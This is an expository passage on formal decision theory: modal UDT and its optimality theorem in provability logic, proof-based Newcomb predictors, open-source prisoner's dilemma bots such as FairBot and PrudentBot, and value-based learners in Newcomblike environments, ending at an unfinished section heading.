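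1. Start with the best outcome and go through the acts in a fixed order. If there is a proof that taking an act leads to this outcome, take that act and stop.
2. If there is no such proof for any act, do the same for the next-best outcome, and so on down to the worst.
3. If the whole search fails, take a default act chosen in advance.

"Taking act 1 leads to outcome 1" is the formula A₁ → U₁, which is true whenever the agent doesn't take act 1. So if PA can prove that the agent won't take some act, it can also prove that the act leads to any given outcome. These misleading proofs are the main danger for an agent of this kind.

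In the universe from *From halting oracles to modal logic*, act 1 gives 10 and act 2 gives 5. Suppose modal UDT checks act 2 first. If PA proved that act 2 gives 10, the agent would take act 2 and get 5, so PA would have proved something false. PA proves only truths, so there is no such proof. The agent then checks whether act 1 gives 10. This follows directly from the universe's code, so the agent takes act 1.

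If modal UDT tries act 1 first, it succeeds at once. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves that the agent takes act 1 and not act 2. PA therefore also proves the spurious statement that if the agent takes act 2, it gets 10, but the agent has already stopped searching.

In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, the forum user cousin_it (2017) describes a version that collects every provable implication before choosing, so it does find this false promise. Fallenstein commented that such an agent either finds no false promises or gets the best outcome anyway. If it can prove that it won't take some act, it can prove that this act leads to the best outcome. It therefore takes an act that it has proved leads to the best outcome, and that outcome must occur because PA proves only truths.

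This reasoning assumes that the agent can prove what each act leads to. The optimality theorem also covers extensional problems in which PA is too weak to prove this.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that for every provably extensional problem there is a true statement φ, expressible in GL, such that modal UDT using PA and φ gets the best outcome any agent can get in that problem. The agent can still be expressed in GL after φ is added, because PA with φ proves ψ exactly when PA alone proves φ → ψ. The agent can therefore look for proofs of φ → (Aᵢ → Uⱼ) in PA alone.

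The proof has four steps:

1. **Each act has a fixed outcome.** For each act, consider an agent that always takes it. This agent gets some definite outcome, and because the problem is extensional, so does every other agent that takes the act. No agent can do better than the best outcome on this list.
2. **The axiom states the list.** Let φ say which outcome each of these fixed policies gets. It is true by construction, though PA may be unable to prove it.
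3. **The best act has a proof.** Because the problem is provably extensional, PA proves that if modal UDT takes an act, it gets what an agent that always takes that act gets. The axiom φ says what that is. So modal UDT can prove that the best act leads to the best outcome on the list, and its search stops there at the latest.
4. **No false promise gets in the way.** Suppose the search stops earlier, at a proof that some act leads to some outcome. The agent takes that act. PA and φ together prove only truths, so the outcome really occurs. It can't be better than the best outcome on the list, so the agent must have found another act that is equally good.

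Fallenstein, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had already proved a version for agents that only search for proofs up to a fixed length. According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, they found it during a two-day visit by Easwaran. They asked whether another agent would have done better, rather than whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently, because the first question seemed easier.

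### A problem that depends on PA's consistency

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a problem in which PA alone is too weak. Act 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and nothing if it isn't. Act 2 always pays $5. PA is consistent, so anyone who takes act 1 gets $10.

The agent in this example is a shortened modal UDT. It takes act 1 if PA proves that doing so pays $10, and otherwise takes act 2 by default. If PA did prove this, the agent would take act 1, and because the proof can be verified within PA, PA would also prove that the agent takes act 1. It would follow in PA that the agent gets $10, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. So the agent finds no proof, takes act 2 and gets $5.

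PA can even prove that taking act 1 yields nothing. The agent takes act 1 only if it finds the proof it is searching for, and the argument above shows that it can find one only if PA is inconsistent, in which case act 1 yields nothing. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* objects that this argument is a poor guide to what would happen if the agent took act 1, because it works backwards from the act to the proof search that would have caused it.

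The same example is awkward for anyone who judges an agent by its own alternatives instead of by what other agents earn. *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes that an act leads to an outcome if GL proves that the act implies the outcome and doesn't prove that the agent won't take the act. By this definition, act 1 leads to nothing and act 2 leads to $5, so the agent chose correctly. But an agent that always takes act 1 gets twice as much.

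The full algorithm also gets $5 if it tries act 1 first, though it does so by finding a proof that act 2 pays $5 rather than by using its default. If it tries act 2 first, it gets $10 by a fluke. The first statement it then checks is that act 2 pays $10. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove this statement along with every other, and the agent would take act 2. So PA can prove that if this agent takes act 1, PA is consistent and act 1 pays $10.

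Adding the axiom that PA is consistent removes the dependence on luck. The agent can then prove directly that act 1 pays $10, and it takes act 1 whichever act it tries first. The theorem's proof would add the same axiom, because the only thing about the payoffs that PA can't decide is whether act 1 pays $10 or nothing.

The added axiom has to be true, not just consistent with PA. By Gödel's theorem, one can add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA without creating a contradiction. Suppose modal UDT uses this axiom and tries act 1 first. It can prove that PA proves everything, so it can prove that its first check succeeds and that it takes act 1. This means it can prove that it won't take act 2, and it follows vacuously that if it takes act 2, it gets $10. In fact the first check fails and the second succeeds, so it takes act 2 expecting $10 and gets $5.

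### Replacing tailored axioms with consistency

The original theorem uses a different axiom for each problem. Fallenstein's later result about matching a rival shows that the axiom needn't list the outcome of every act, because the rival can be the best fixed policy. Once modal UDT can prove what outcome that policy gets, it can also prove, by extensionality, that the same act would get it the same outcome. Its search therefore stops at that outcome or an equally good one.

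Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that axioms made for particular problems are unnecessary, because a strong enough consistency statement always works. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. In GL, PA+n is PA with the single axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row, so the axiom is ¬□⊥ for PA+1 and ¬□□⊥ for PA+2.

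These axioms are enough because formulas without variables are very limited in GL. *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (Čačić and Kovač, 2013) describes the standard result that each one is equivalent to a combination, using "and", "or" and "not", of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. The statement φ has no variables, so it is equivalent to such a combination. Suppose the longest term is □ⁿ⊥. Each shorter term implies □ⁿ⊥, so the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ implies that every term is false, which determines whether the combination is true. Since φ is true, PA+n proves it.

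One can picture this as a series of levels, numbered from 0. At level 0, every statement counts as provable. At each higher level, a statement counts as provable if it holds at all the levels below. □ⁿ⊥ is then true at levels below n and false from level n upwards. *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (2020) relies on the fact that GL proves a formula without variables exactly when the formula holds at every level. The formula's real truth value is the one it has at all sufficiently high levels.

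The table shows what modal UDT does at each level in the problem about PA's consistency:

| Level | Payoff of act 1 | PA, trying act 1 first | PA, trying act 2 first | PA+1, trying act 1 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 1 |
| 1 | $10 | Act 2 | Act 1 | Act 1 |
| 2 and above | $10 | Act 2 | Act 1 | Act 1 |

The agent in the third column takes act 1 at level 0 and gets nothing, so PA can't prove that act 1 pays $10. The agent in the fourth column doesn't take act 1 at level 0, so the low payoff there doesn't prevent the proof. Level 0 doesn't affect what PA+1 can prove, because its axiom is false there, and act 1 pays $10 at every other level.

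The ladder also shows how large n has to be. Each layer of boxes in a formula can raise the level at which the formula's truth value settles by at most one. PA+n can therefore prove the payoff of every act in a problem whose boxes are nested at most n deep, so modal UDT with PA+n is unbeatable on all provably extensional problems of that kind. With PA alone, it is unbeatable on all provably extensional problems without boxes, including Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and the reversed problem.

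### Why this does not contradict the impossibility result

The impossibility theorem is that every version of modal UDT loses in some problem. The optimality theorem is that for every problem, some version doesn't lose. Both can be true because the version that doesn't lose can depend on the problem, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others.

A series of harder problems illustrates this. Act 2 still pays $5, and act 1 pays $10 if a stated system is consistent and nothing otherwise. The payoffs below follow from these definitions, for modal UDT trying act 1 first:

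| Agent | PA must be consistent | PA+1 must be consistent | PA+2 must be consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT with PA | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Modal UDT with PA+1 | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Modal UDT with PA+2 | $10 | $10 | $5 |
| Modal UDT with PA+3 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take act 1 | $10 | $10 | $10 |

Each version gets $5 in the problem about the consistency of its own axioms, and the next version gets $10 in that problem. The series never ends, because Gödel's second theorem applies to each of these systems as well as to PA. Saitou and Noguchi (2026) report a computer-checked proof of the theorem in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*. Their version covers every consistent theory of arithmetic that is stronger than a certain fragment of PA and whose axioms meet a technical condition on how they can be defined.

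Always taking act 1 does best in the table because all these systems are in fact consistent. If act 1 instead paid $10 only when PA was inconsistent, this policy would get nothing, while each version of modal UDT in the table would take act 2 and get $5.

### Whether the axiom gives away the answer

One could object that the optimality theorem is too easy. Each extensional problem has some fixed policy that is unbeatable in it, so a pile of cards that each name one act also contains a winner for every problem. Nobody would call the pile a good decision theory, because someone has to work out which card to use. Similarly, if φ has to be written into modal UDT by someone who already knows the outcome of each act, that person has already solved most of the decision problem.

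This is a fair criticism of the first version of the theorem. Its axiom gives the agent the same information that Yudkowsky gave Gloria by definition. The agent still has to prove that the payoffs of fixed policies also apply to an agent that reasons as it does, and avoid acting on false promises. After that, it only has to pick the largest payoff.

The objection is much weaker against the consistency version. The axiom of PA+n doesn't mention acts, payoffs or predictors, and one choice of n works for infinitely many problems that call for different acts. Whoever builds the agent needs to know only an upper limit on how deeply the problems nest their boxes. Setting n too high doesn't reduce the agent's earnings in these problems, since the stronger axioms are still true and prove everything the weaker ones do. Anyone who thinks PA proves only truths also has an independent reason to accept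 these axioms, since they should think that PA is consistent, then that PA+1 is, and so on.

The builder still has to supply that limit, and an agent whose n is too small can lose without detecting the problem. Ideally, the agent would find a suitable n itself. In the comments on *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein suggests that the agent try PA first and move up to PA+1, PA+2 and so on if it can't prove what an act leads to. This wouldn't help in the problem about PA's consistency if the agent tries act 1 first. PA proves an implication for each act there, including the misleading one that act 1 yields nothing, so the agent wouldn't move up.

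*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes another design, escalating modal UDT, which moves to a stronger system each time a proof search fails. Later searches can then prove that earlier ones failed. But if the agent first uses PA to check whether act 1 pays $10, it never repeats that check with a stronger system. It eventually proves that act 2 pays $5 and settles for the $5.

A more drastic solution is to give the agent all the consistency axioms at once. They settle every formula of GL without variables, so the proof of the optimality theorem would apply to every provably extensional problem that GL can express. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out such an agent, because no single formula of GL can describe a search that uses infinitely many of these axioms. But the language of arithmetic can describe it, so one could write a universe in that language that computes what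 this agent does and rewards any agent that does something else.

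## Predictors that work by proof

The optimality theorem covers provably extensional problems, in which agents that act alike get the same outcome. A problem meets this condition if its universe program uses the agent only by running it, as in the usual version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor could instead search PA for a proof that the agent takes one box. In provability logic, the universe then refers to the agent's act inside a □.

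The first step of the theorem's proof, that each act has a fixed outcome, fails for a predictor that works by proof. Such a predictor can pay one agent that one-boxes and not another, because PA may be able to prove only the first agent's choice. We therefore can't use what a fixed policy gets from an act to infer what modal UDT would get from it.

### Newcomb's problem with a proving predictor

Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if PA proves that the agent takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty. An agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000. Modal UDT using PA takes whatever its default act is, and does much worse. Fallenstein and Soares first got its choice wrong on a whiteboard, and found the mistake in their proof after a program they wrote gave a different answer.

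The levels used for the optimality theorem, at which a statement counts as provable if it holds at all lower levels, show why. This table is worked out for a version that tries one-boxing first:

| Level | Modal UDT's choice | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | Both boxes | Full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | Both boxes | Empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | One box | Empty | $0 |
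| 4 and above | Default | Empty | $0 or $1,000 |

By level 4, each choice has had two different payoffs at lower levels, so the agent can't prove what either choice pays. The box is empty even if the default is to take one box, because the agent takes both at levels 1 and 2 and PA therefore can't prove that it takes one. Adding consistency axioms to the agent's searches only makes the same pattern start at a higher level. (If the agent tries two-boxing first, the result is stranger. The only payoff it can prove is that one-boxing pays nothing, so it takes one box and gets nothing.)

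An agent can do better if its axioms are stronger than the predictor's and its search is limited. In *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, the predictor searches all proofs in PA. The agent searches proofs up to some large length N in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is strong enough to prove that PA proves only truths. The agent first looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down.

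Because the agent's search is limited, PA can prove what the agent chooses by tracing its run step by step. ZFC can prove that PA can do this and that everything PA proves is true. ZFC can therefore prove that the agent takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does. It follows that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so the agent takes one box and gets the money.

The agent loses if we swap the two searches, so that the predictor uses ZFC up to length N and the agent uses PA without a limit. The agent can now trace the predictor's run and prove what is in the box. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, PA proves that taking both pays $1,000 and doesn't prove that any act pays more. The agent takes both boxes either way. The predictor can prove this, so it leaves the box empty.

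This is a formal case in which an agent earns less because it can simulate its predictor. One commenter notes that the agent's axioms don't prove the predictor's axioms consistent, so one could argue that two-boxing is right here. The commenter still finds it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing pays nothing and doesn't prove that it pays $1,000,000.

### Two universes that no theory can win

Patrick LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, found a much simpler pair of problems that rules out a general optimality theorem for predictors of this kind. In both problems, an agent presses a left or a right button. The left universe gives the better outcome if PA proves that the agent presses left, and the right universe does if PA proves that the agent presses right. If a means that the agent presses left, the left universe is P(a) = □a and the right universe is P(a) = □¬a.

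A fixed policy wins in each universe, because PA can prove that an agent that always presses left does so, and likewise for right. But no modal decision theory wins in both. Let A mean that the theory presses left in the left universe, and B that it presses left in the right universe. The proof is short:

1. A theory can refer to outcomes only inside boxes. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every boxed formula would be true in both universes. The theory would then press the same button in both. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □⊥ → (A ↔ B).
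2. Suppose the theory wins in both universes. Then PA proves A and also proves ¬B, so it proves that the theory presses different buttons.
3. From these two results, PA proves ¬□⊥, its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can do so only if it is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, no theory wins in both universes.

The prover, which presses left if PA proves that the better outcome will occur, shows how a theory can fail here. In the left universe, it presses left, and PA proves that it does. In the right universe, the statement that it presses left is equivalent to □□⊥. This is false, so the prover presses right. But PA can't prove that □□⊥ is false, so the predictor can't verify that the prover presses right, and it doesn't pay.

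These two universes defeat every theory, unlike an evil problem, which is designed to defeat only one. Stronger axioms don't help, because the agent still uses them inside boxes, and step 1 applies to any boxed formula.

Giving the predictor stronger axioms might avoid this problem. If the universes use PA+100, step 3 no longer leads to a contradiction, because PA+100 proves that PA is consistent. A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* concluded that an agent could then win in both universes by taking one act if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. The commenter also thought that if there are N acts, and a universe that rewards each one, some theory wins in every universe exactly when the predictor uses PA+M with M at least N − 1.

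The suggestion works if the agent can search for something other than its payoff. Suppose each universe carries a label, and the agent presses left if PA proves that the label reads "left". In the right universe, it would press left only if PA were inconsistent. PA+1 rules this out and so proves that the agent presses right. A predictor using PA+1 therefore pays this agent in both universes. (With labels, PA+1 is in fact enough for any number of acts, so the commenter's condition is too strict.)

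But the suggestion fails for modal decision theories as Fallenstein defined them, because they can refer only to outcomes. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove both that the agent presses left and that it presses right, so both universes would give the better outcome. The agent's searches would then have the same results in both universes, and it would press the same button. PA+100 would therefore have to prove its own consistency to prove that the agent presses different buttons in the two universes. The same argument works for a predictor using PA+n, for any n.

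### An act that pays unless the agent provably refuses it

Fallenstein constructed another problem in which modal UDT goes wrong because it misjudges one of its acts. Act 2 always pays $5. Act 1 pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it pays nothing. With a₁ and a₂ for the two acts, the payoffs are:

- $10: a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁
- $5: a₂
- $0: a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

No agent gets the $0, because PA proves only true statements. If PA proves that an agent doesn't take act 1, the agent doesn't take it. An agent that always takes act 1 gets $10, but modal UDT using PA takes act 2 and gets $5.

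To see why, let X be the statement that if modal UDT takes act 1, then PA proves that it doesn't. PA proves X by Löb's theorem:

1. Suppose PA proves X. Then PA also proves that taking act 1 pays nothing, because an agent gets $0 exactly when it takes act 1 and PA proves that it doesn't.
2. PA proves that act 2 pays $5, so modal UDT's search stops there at the latest. It therefore takes act 1 only if it first finds a proof that act 1 pays $10 or $5.
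3. Such a proof would conflict with the proof that act 1 pays nothing. Together, they would prove that the agent doesn't take act 1. So if the agent takes act 1, PA proves that it doesn't, which is X.
4. PA can carry out this argument itself. It therefore proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

If modal UDT took act 1, PA would have proved a falsehood. So it takes act 2, having proved that act 1 pays nothing.

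Fallenstein's argument applies only to modal UDT with PA, though one can build a similar problem for a stronger system. Whether stronger axioms help in the original problem depends on the order in which the agent tries the acts, as this table shows. It is worked out from the definitions:

| Level | PA, trying act 1 first | PA+1, trying act 1 first | PA+1, trying act 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Act 1, $0 | Act 1, $0 | Act 2, $5 |
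| 1 | Act 2, $5 | Act 1, $10 | Act 2, $5 |
| 2 | Act 2, $5 | Act 1, $10 | Act 1, $0 |
| 3 and above | Act 2, $5 | Act 1, $10 | Act 2, $5 |

PA+1 ignores level 0. In the middle column, act 1 pays $10 at every level above 0, so the agent can prove this and takes act 1. In the last column, the agent takes act 1 only at level 2, where it pays nothing, so PA+1 proves that act 1 pays nothing. With PA+n, this agent takes act 1 only at level n + 1, where act 1 also pays nothing. So if the agent tries act 2 first, no consistency axiom will get it the $10.

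### When the predictor knows far more than the agent

These failures might arise because the predictor is too weak to follow the agent's reasoning. Escalating modal UDT is an agent that moves to a stronger system for each new proof search. LaVictoire conjectured that if the predictor's system is stronger than all of these, the predictor will always be right and the agent will take the act that is best given a correct prediction.

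*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives a counterexample to each part. In both universes, act 2 pays $5, and the payoff of act 1 depends on whether PA+100 proves that the agent takes act 2:

| | Act 1, if PA+100 proves act 2 | Act 1, if it doesn't | Act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First universe | $10 | $0 | $5 |
| Second universe | $0 | $10 | $5 |

In the first universe, the agent would get $10 only by taking act 1 after PA+100 had proved that it would take act 2. That can't happen, because PA+100 proves only truths. The agent therefore finds no proof that act 1 pays $10. It takes act 2, which is the best it can do.

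However, PA+100 can't prove that the agent takes act 2. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that the agent takes act 2, so act 1 would pay $10. PA could prove this, so the agent's first search would succeed and the agent would take act 1. To prove that the agent takes act 2, PA+100 would therefore have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do. The predictor thus fails to predict the agent's choice, even though the agent is much weaker.

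The second universe is Fallenstein's $5-and-$10 problem with a stronger predictor. To prove that act 1 pays $10, the agent would have to prove that if it takes act 1, PA+100 doesn't prove that it takes act 2. This amounts to proving that PA+100 is consistent. The agent makes only four searches, all in systems far weaker than PA+100, so it doesn't find a proof. It takes act 2 and gets $5, while an agent that always takes act 1 gets $10.

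The post suggests a predictor that can use all true arithmetical statements up to some level of complexity as axioms. This predictor could always forecast what modal UDT will do, but no ordinary program could list all of those axioms.

### Replacing the agent or changing its act

So far, we have mostly judged an agent by asking whether another agent would have done better in its place. We could also ask whether this agent would have done better by acting otherwise. *Third-person counterfactuals* says the second question is the one we really seem to care about. A deterministic program can return only one answer on a given problem, so it is logically impossible for it to return another. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that a decision theory for agents that are part of their environment needs a way to reason about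 such impossible suppositions. They discuss two attempts, one based on graphs and one on proof search.

Whether another agent does better and whether the agent itself would have done better by choosing differently are separate questions. In an evil problem, the answer to the first is yes and the answer to the second is no. In the $5-and-$10 problem, both answers seem to be yes. An agent that always takes act 1 gets $10. If modal UDT had taken act 1, PA wouldn't have proved that modal UDT refuses act 1, because PA proves only truths, so modal UDT would have got $10 too.

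*Third-person counterfactuals* defines "leads to" in terms of proof, which changes the answer to the second question. Under this definition, a problem is "fully informative" for an agent if each act leads to some outcome. On such a problem, modal UDT always takes an act that leads to the best of these outcomes, because it searches from the best outcome down and can't stop at a worse one.

The $5-and-$10 problem is fully informative for modal UDT. Act 2 leads to $5 and act 1 leads to nothing, so modal UDT counts as having chosen optimally. In Newcomb's problem with the PA predictor, the version of modal UDT that tries one-boxing first can't prove a payoff for either act, so the definition gives no answer. We then at least have a sign that the agent may choose badly, which we don't have in the $5-and-$10 problem.

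Fallenstein traces the error to a step meant to protect the agent from false conclusions about payoffs. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the agent starts by "playing chicken with the universe". If it can prove that it won't take some act, it immediately takes that act. A sound system can therefore never prove in advance that the agent won't take an act, which keeps the agent from deriving absurd payoffs for it. Modal UDT has no such step, but its search has a similar effect.

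The drawback is that the device also determines what the agent concludes about acts it doesn't take. PA can't rule out that modal UDT takes act 1, but it can prove that modal UDT takes act 1 only if PA also proves that it refuses act 1. In the $5-and-$10 problem, act 1 pays nothing in exactly that case. The agent therefore concludes that act 1 pays nothing, which is true in the impossible cases it considers but wrong about what it would ordinarily get by taking act 1.

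### Programs that read each other's code

The predictor can also be another player with its own interests. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that play a single round after reading each other's source code. Each program cooperates or defects. Defecting pays a program more whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Their **modal agents** choose by looking for proofs about how the opponent acts towards them and towards simpler programs. They include:

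- **CooperateBot** always cooperates, and **DefectBot** always defects.
- **FairBot** cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it.
- **PrudentBot** cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs. FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, although it would earn more by defecting. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. Neither FairBot nor PrudentBot ever cooperates with a program that defects against it.

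PrudentBot therefore looks like a candidate for the best program, but Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to calling any program optimal. The simplest is that no program does best against every opponent, because for any program X there is an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. That opponent has to recognise X's code, which modal agents can't do because they respond only to behaviour. But a similar problem remains when all the programs are modal agents. If two modal agents ever act differently towards some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. One example is TrollBot, which rewards programs for letting DefectBot exploit them by cooperating with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot.

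What counts as the best result also depends on which rivals we allow. JustBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact code and defects against everything else can exploit JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot and FairBot behave identically and modal agents can't tell them apart.

Modal agents also have limited foresight. WaitFairBot with a delay of K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with WaitFairBot. It defects at every level up to K, just as DefectBot does. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot does so at every level above some number n. If K is larger than n, the agent also defects against WaitFairBot at level K, so PA+K can't prove that the agent cooperates, and WaitFairBot defects. Barasz and colleagues only sketch the proof. CooperateBot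 gets WaitFairBot to cooperate whatever the delay, because CooperateBot cooperates at every level.

The results in this table follow from the definitions:

| Opponent | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | PrudentBot exploits it |
| DefectBot | DefectBot exploits it | Both defect | Both defect |
| FairBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
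| PrudentBot | PrudentBot exploits it | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| TrollBot | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both defect |
| WaitFairBot, long delay | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both defect |

Across these six opponents, PrudentBot dominates FairBot, but it doesn't dominate CooperateBot, which does better against TrollBot and WaitFairBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect programs like TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally, and think PrudentBot may be good enough against the modal agents one is likely to meet, though they don't know how to make that idea precise. They suggest that some of the obstacles might disappear if programs could also reason about all possible opponents at once, for example by proving that no program can exploit a given opponent.

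## Agents that must learn how the predictor behaves

The agents so far started with a description of the predictor, such as its accuracy or its source code. An agent might instead have to face the predictor many times and learn from its payoffs how the predictor behaves. A natural benchmark for such an agent is the best fixed policy, the one it would have followed from the start if it had known everything. A fixed policy can also be a fixed set of probabilities, such as taking one box 70% of the time.

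### Payoffs that depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn from rewards by trial and error. Researchers usually assume that a reward depends only on the agent's situation and act. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In their **Newcomblike decision processes**, the rewards and the chances of moving between states can also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its acts.

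One example is a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so careful days have fewer accidents and careful driving looks better. But if the car always drives carefully, other drivers learn this and cut in front of it, and careful driving then works less well than it did when the style was random.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. As in Scott Aaronson's version, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability x that the agent has of taking one box, and it can't foresee the individual choice. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the transparent box holds 5. The average payoffs are:

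- Taking one box: 10x
- Taking both boxes: 10x + 5
- The policy as a whole: x × 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

For any policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. But the policy's earnings rise with x, its probability of taking one box, from 5 if it always takes both to 10 if it always takes one.

This conflict arises because the predictor responds only to the probabilities. If it instead predicted each choice with a fixed accuracy, the box would be full more often when the agent took one box. A learner that recorded each act's payoffs would then find that one-boxing pays more, as long as the predictor was accurate enough.

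### Where a learner can settle

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep an estimate of each act's reward and mostly take the act with the highest estimate. They call a policy **strongly ratifiable** if it takes only acts that have the highest expected reward for an agent following that policy. This resembles ratificationism in philosophy, with the policy as the decision and each choice as the act.

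If a learner's policy settles, it provably settles on a strongly ratifiable policy. The proof assumes that the learner's chance of taking an act with the highest estimated payoff approaches 1, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If some other act had a higher expected payoff under the final policy, the learner would eventually detect this and move away from that policy.

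In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box. A learner that settles on a policy therefore ends up earning 5 a round, while an agent that always one-boxes earns 10.

The table compares the best fixed policy with the strongly ratifiable ones in five of Bell and colleagues' problems. The earnings follow from the problems' definitions.

| Problem | Best fixed policy | Strongly ratifiable policies |
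|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always one-box: 10 | Always two-box: 5 |
| Death in Damascus | Each city half the time: 5 | The same: 5 |
| Coordination game | Always A: 2 | Always A: 2; always B: 1; A a third of the time: 0.67 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Always the same move: 0 | Each move a third of the time: −3 |
| Penalty for predictability | Act 1 50.5% of the time: 0.5025 | Always act 1: −24 |

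In Death in Damascus, the agent picks one of two cities and gets 10 if it avoids Death, who picks a city with the same probabilities as the agent. In the next two problems, the opponent also copies the agent's probabilities. In the coordination game, the agent gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and otherwise nothing. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, it gets 1 for a win, nothing for a draw and −10 for a loss. In the last problem, act 1 always gives the agent 1 more than act 2, but both payoffs fall steeply as the agent's probabilities move away from one half.

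A ratifiable policy can be the best one, as in Death in Damascus. But in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the only ratifiable policy is the worst fixed policy. Always playing rock would guarantee a draw, but a learner that kept playing rock would notice that paper would win.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the payoffs and transitions change continuously with the policy. They think the continuity assumption is realistic because a predictor may have to estimate the agent's probabilities from samples, even if it has the agent's source code.

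A learner that stops exploring need only satisfy a weaker condition, that all the acts it still takes have the same payoff. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition, so such a learner could settle on one-boxing because it had stopped testing two-boxing, not because it had discovered how the predictor works. In the last problem in the table, the best policy mixes two acts with different payoffs, so the learner can't settle on it. It can settle only on always taking one of the two acts, for a payoff of −24 or −25.

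### Learners that never settle

Some learners, such as **ε-greedy** ones, can't settle at all in Death in Damascus. They take the act with the highest estimated value except on a small fraction ε of rounds, when they try another. As ε shrinks, they get closer to always taking a single act, but settling would require an even mixture of acts.

A **softmax** learner can mix acts because it gives each act a probability that rises with its estimated payoff. The learner favours higher estimates more strongly as it lowers a parameter called the temperature over time. Bell and colleagues tested this learner on a version of Death in Damascus where going to Aleppo when Death is there pays 5 rather than nothing. The best policy is to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time, which is also the only ratifiable policy.

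They set the temperature in round n to n^−α, so a larger α means faster cooling. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds. They did 20,000 runs for each α that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, where the success rate changed abruptly. A learner stuck on always choosing Aleppo would estimate its value at 5, so a run counted as a success if the final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. Learners that cooled slowly enough reliably found the right mixture.

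Slow cooling doesn't always make the learner's policy settle. In Bell and colleagues' Repellor Problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take each of three acts a third of the time. Near that policy, if the learner takes one act slightly more often than the others, that act also brings a higher reward, so the learner takes it more often still. Bell and colleagues prove that the learner's policy almost surely never settles if the learner keeps exploring, updates all its estimates at the same rate, and responds ever more sharply to small differences between those estimates.

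They conjecture that neither kind of learner settles in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, and five runs of each support this. In the ε-greedy runs, with ε at 0.01, the learner switched from one favourite move to another in longer and longer cycles. Even without settling, such a learner does far better than the ratifiable policy, which averages −3 a round. At any moment, it plays one move 99% of the time, so it averages about −0.09 a round.

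Not settling can also help in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an ε-greedy learner compares the average payoff of each act so far and explores on 1% of rounds. If it starts by two-boxing, two-boxing pays about 5.1 on average and its occasional one-boxing pays about 0.1. It therefore keeps two-boxing and averages about 5.05 over all rounds.

If the learner instead starts with a long record of successful one-boxing, one-boxing yields about 9.9 and its occasional attempts at two-boxing yield about 14.9. These attempts raise the average for two-boxing until the learner switches. Two-boxing then yields only about 5.1, so its average falls and the learner soon goes back to one-boxing. The learner two-boxes on about 2% of rounds and averages about 9.9 per round. These figures are calculated from the definitions, not taken from experiments. The same learning rule can therefore earn nearly the maximum or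 about half of it, depending on how it starts.

### Regret about acts and regret about policies

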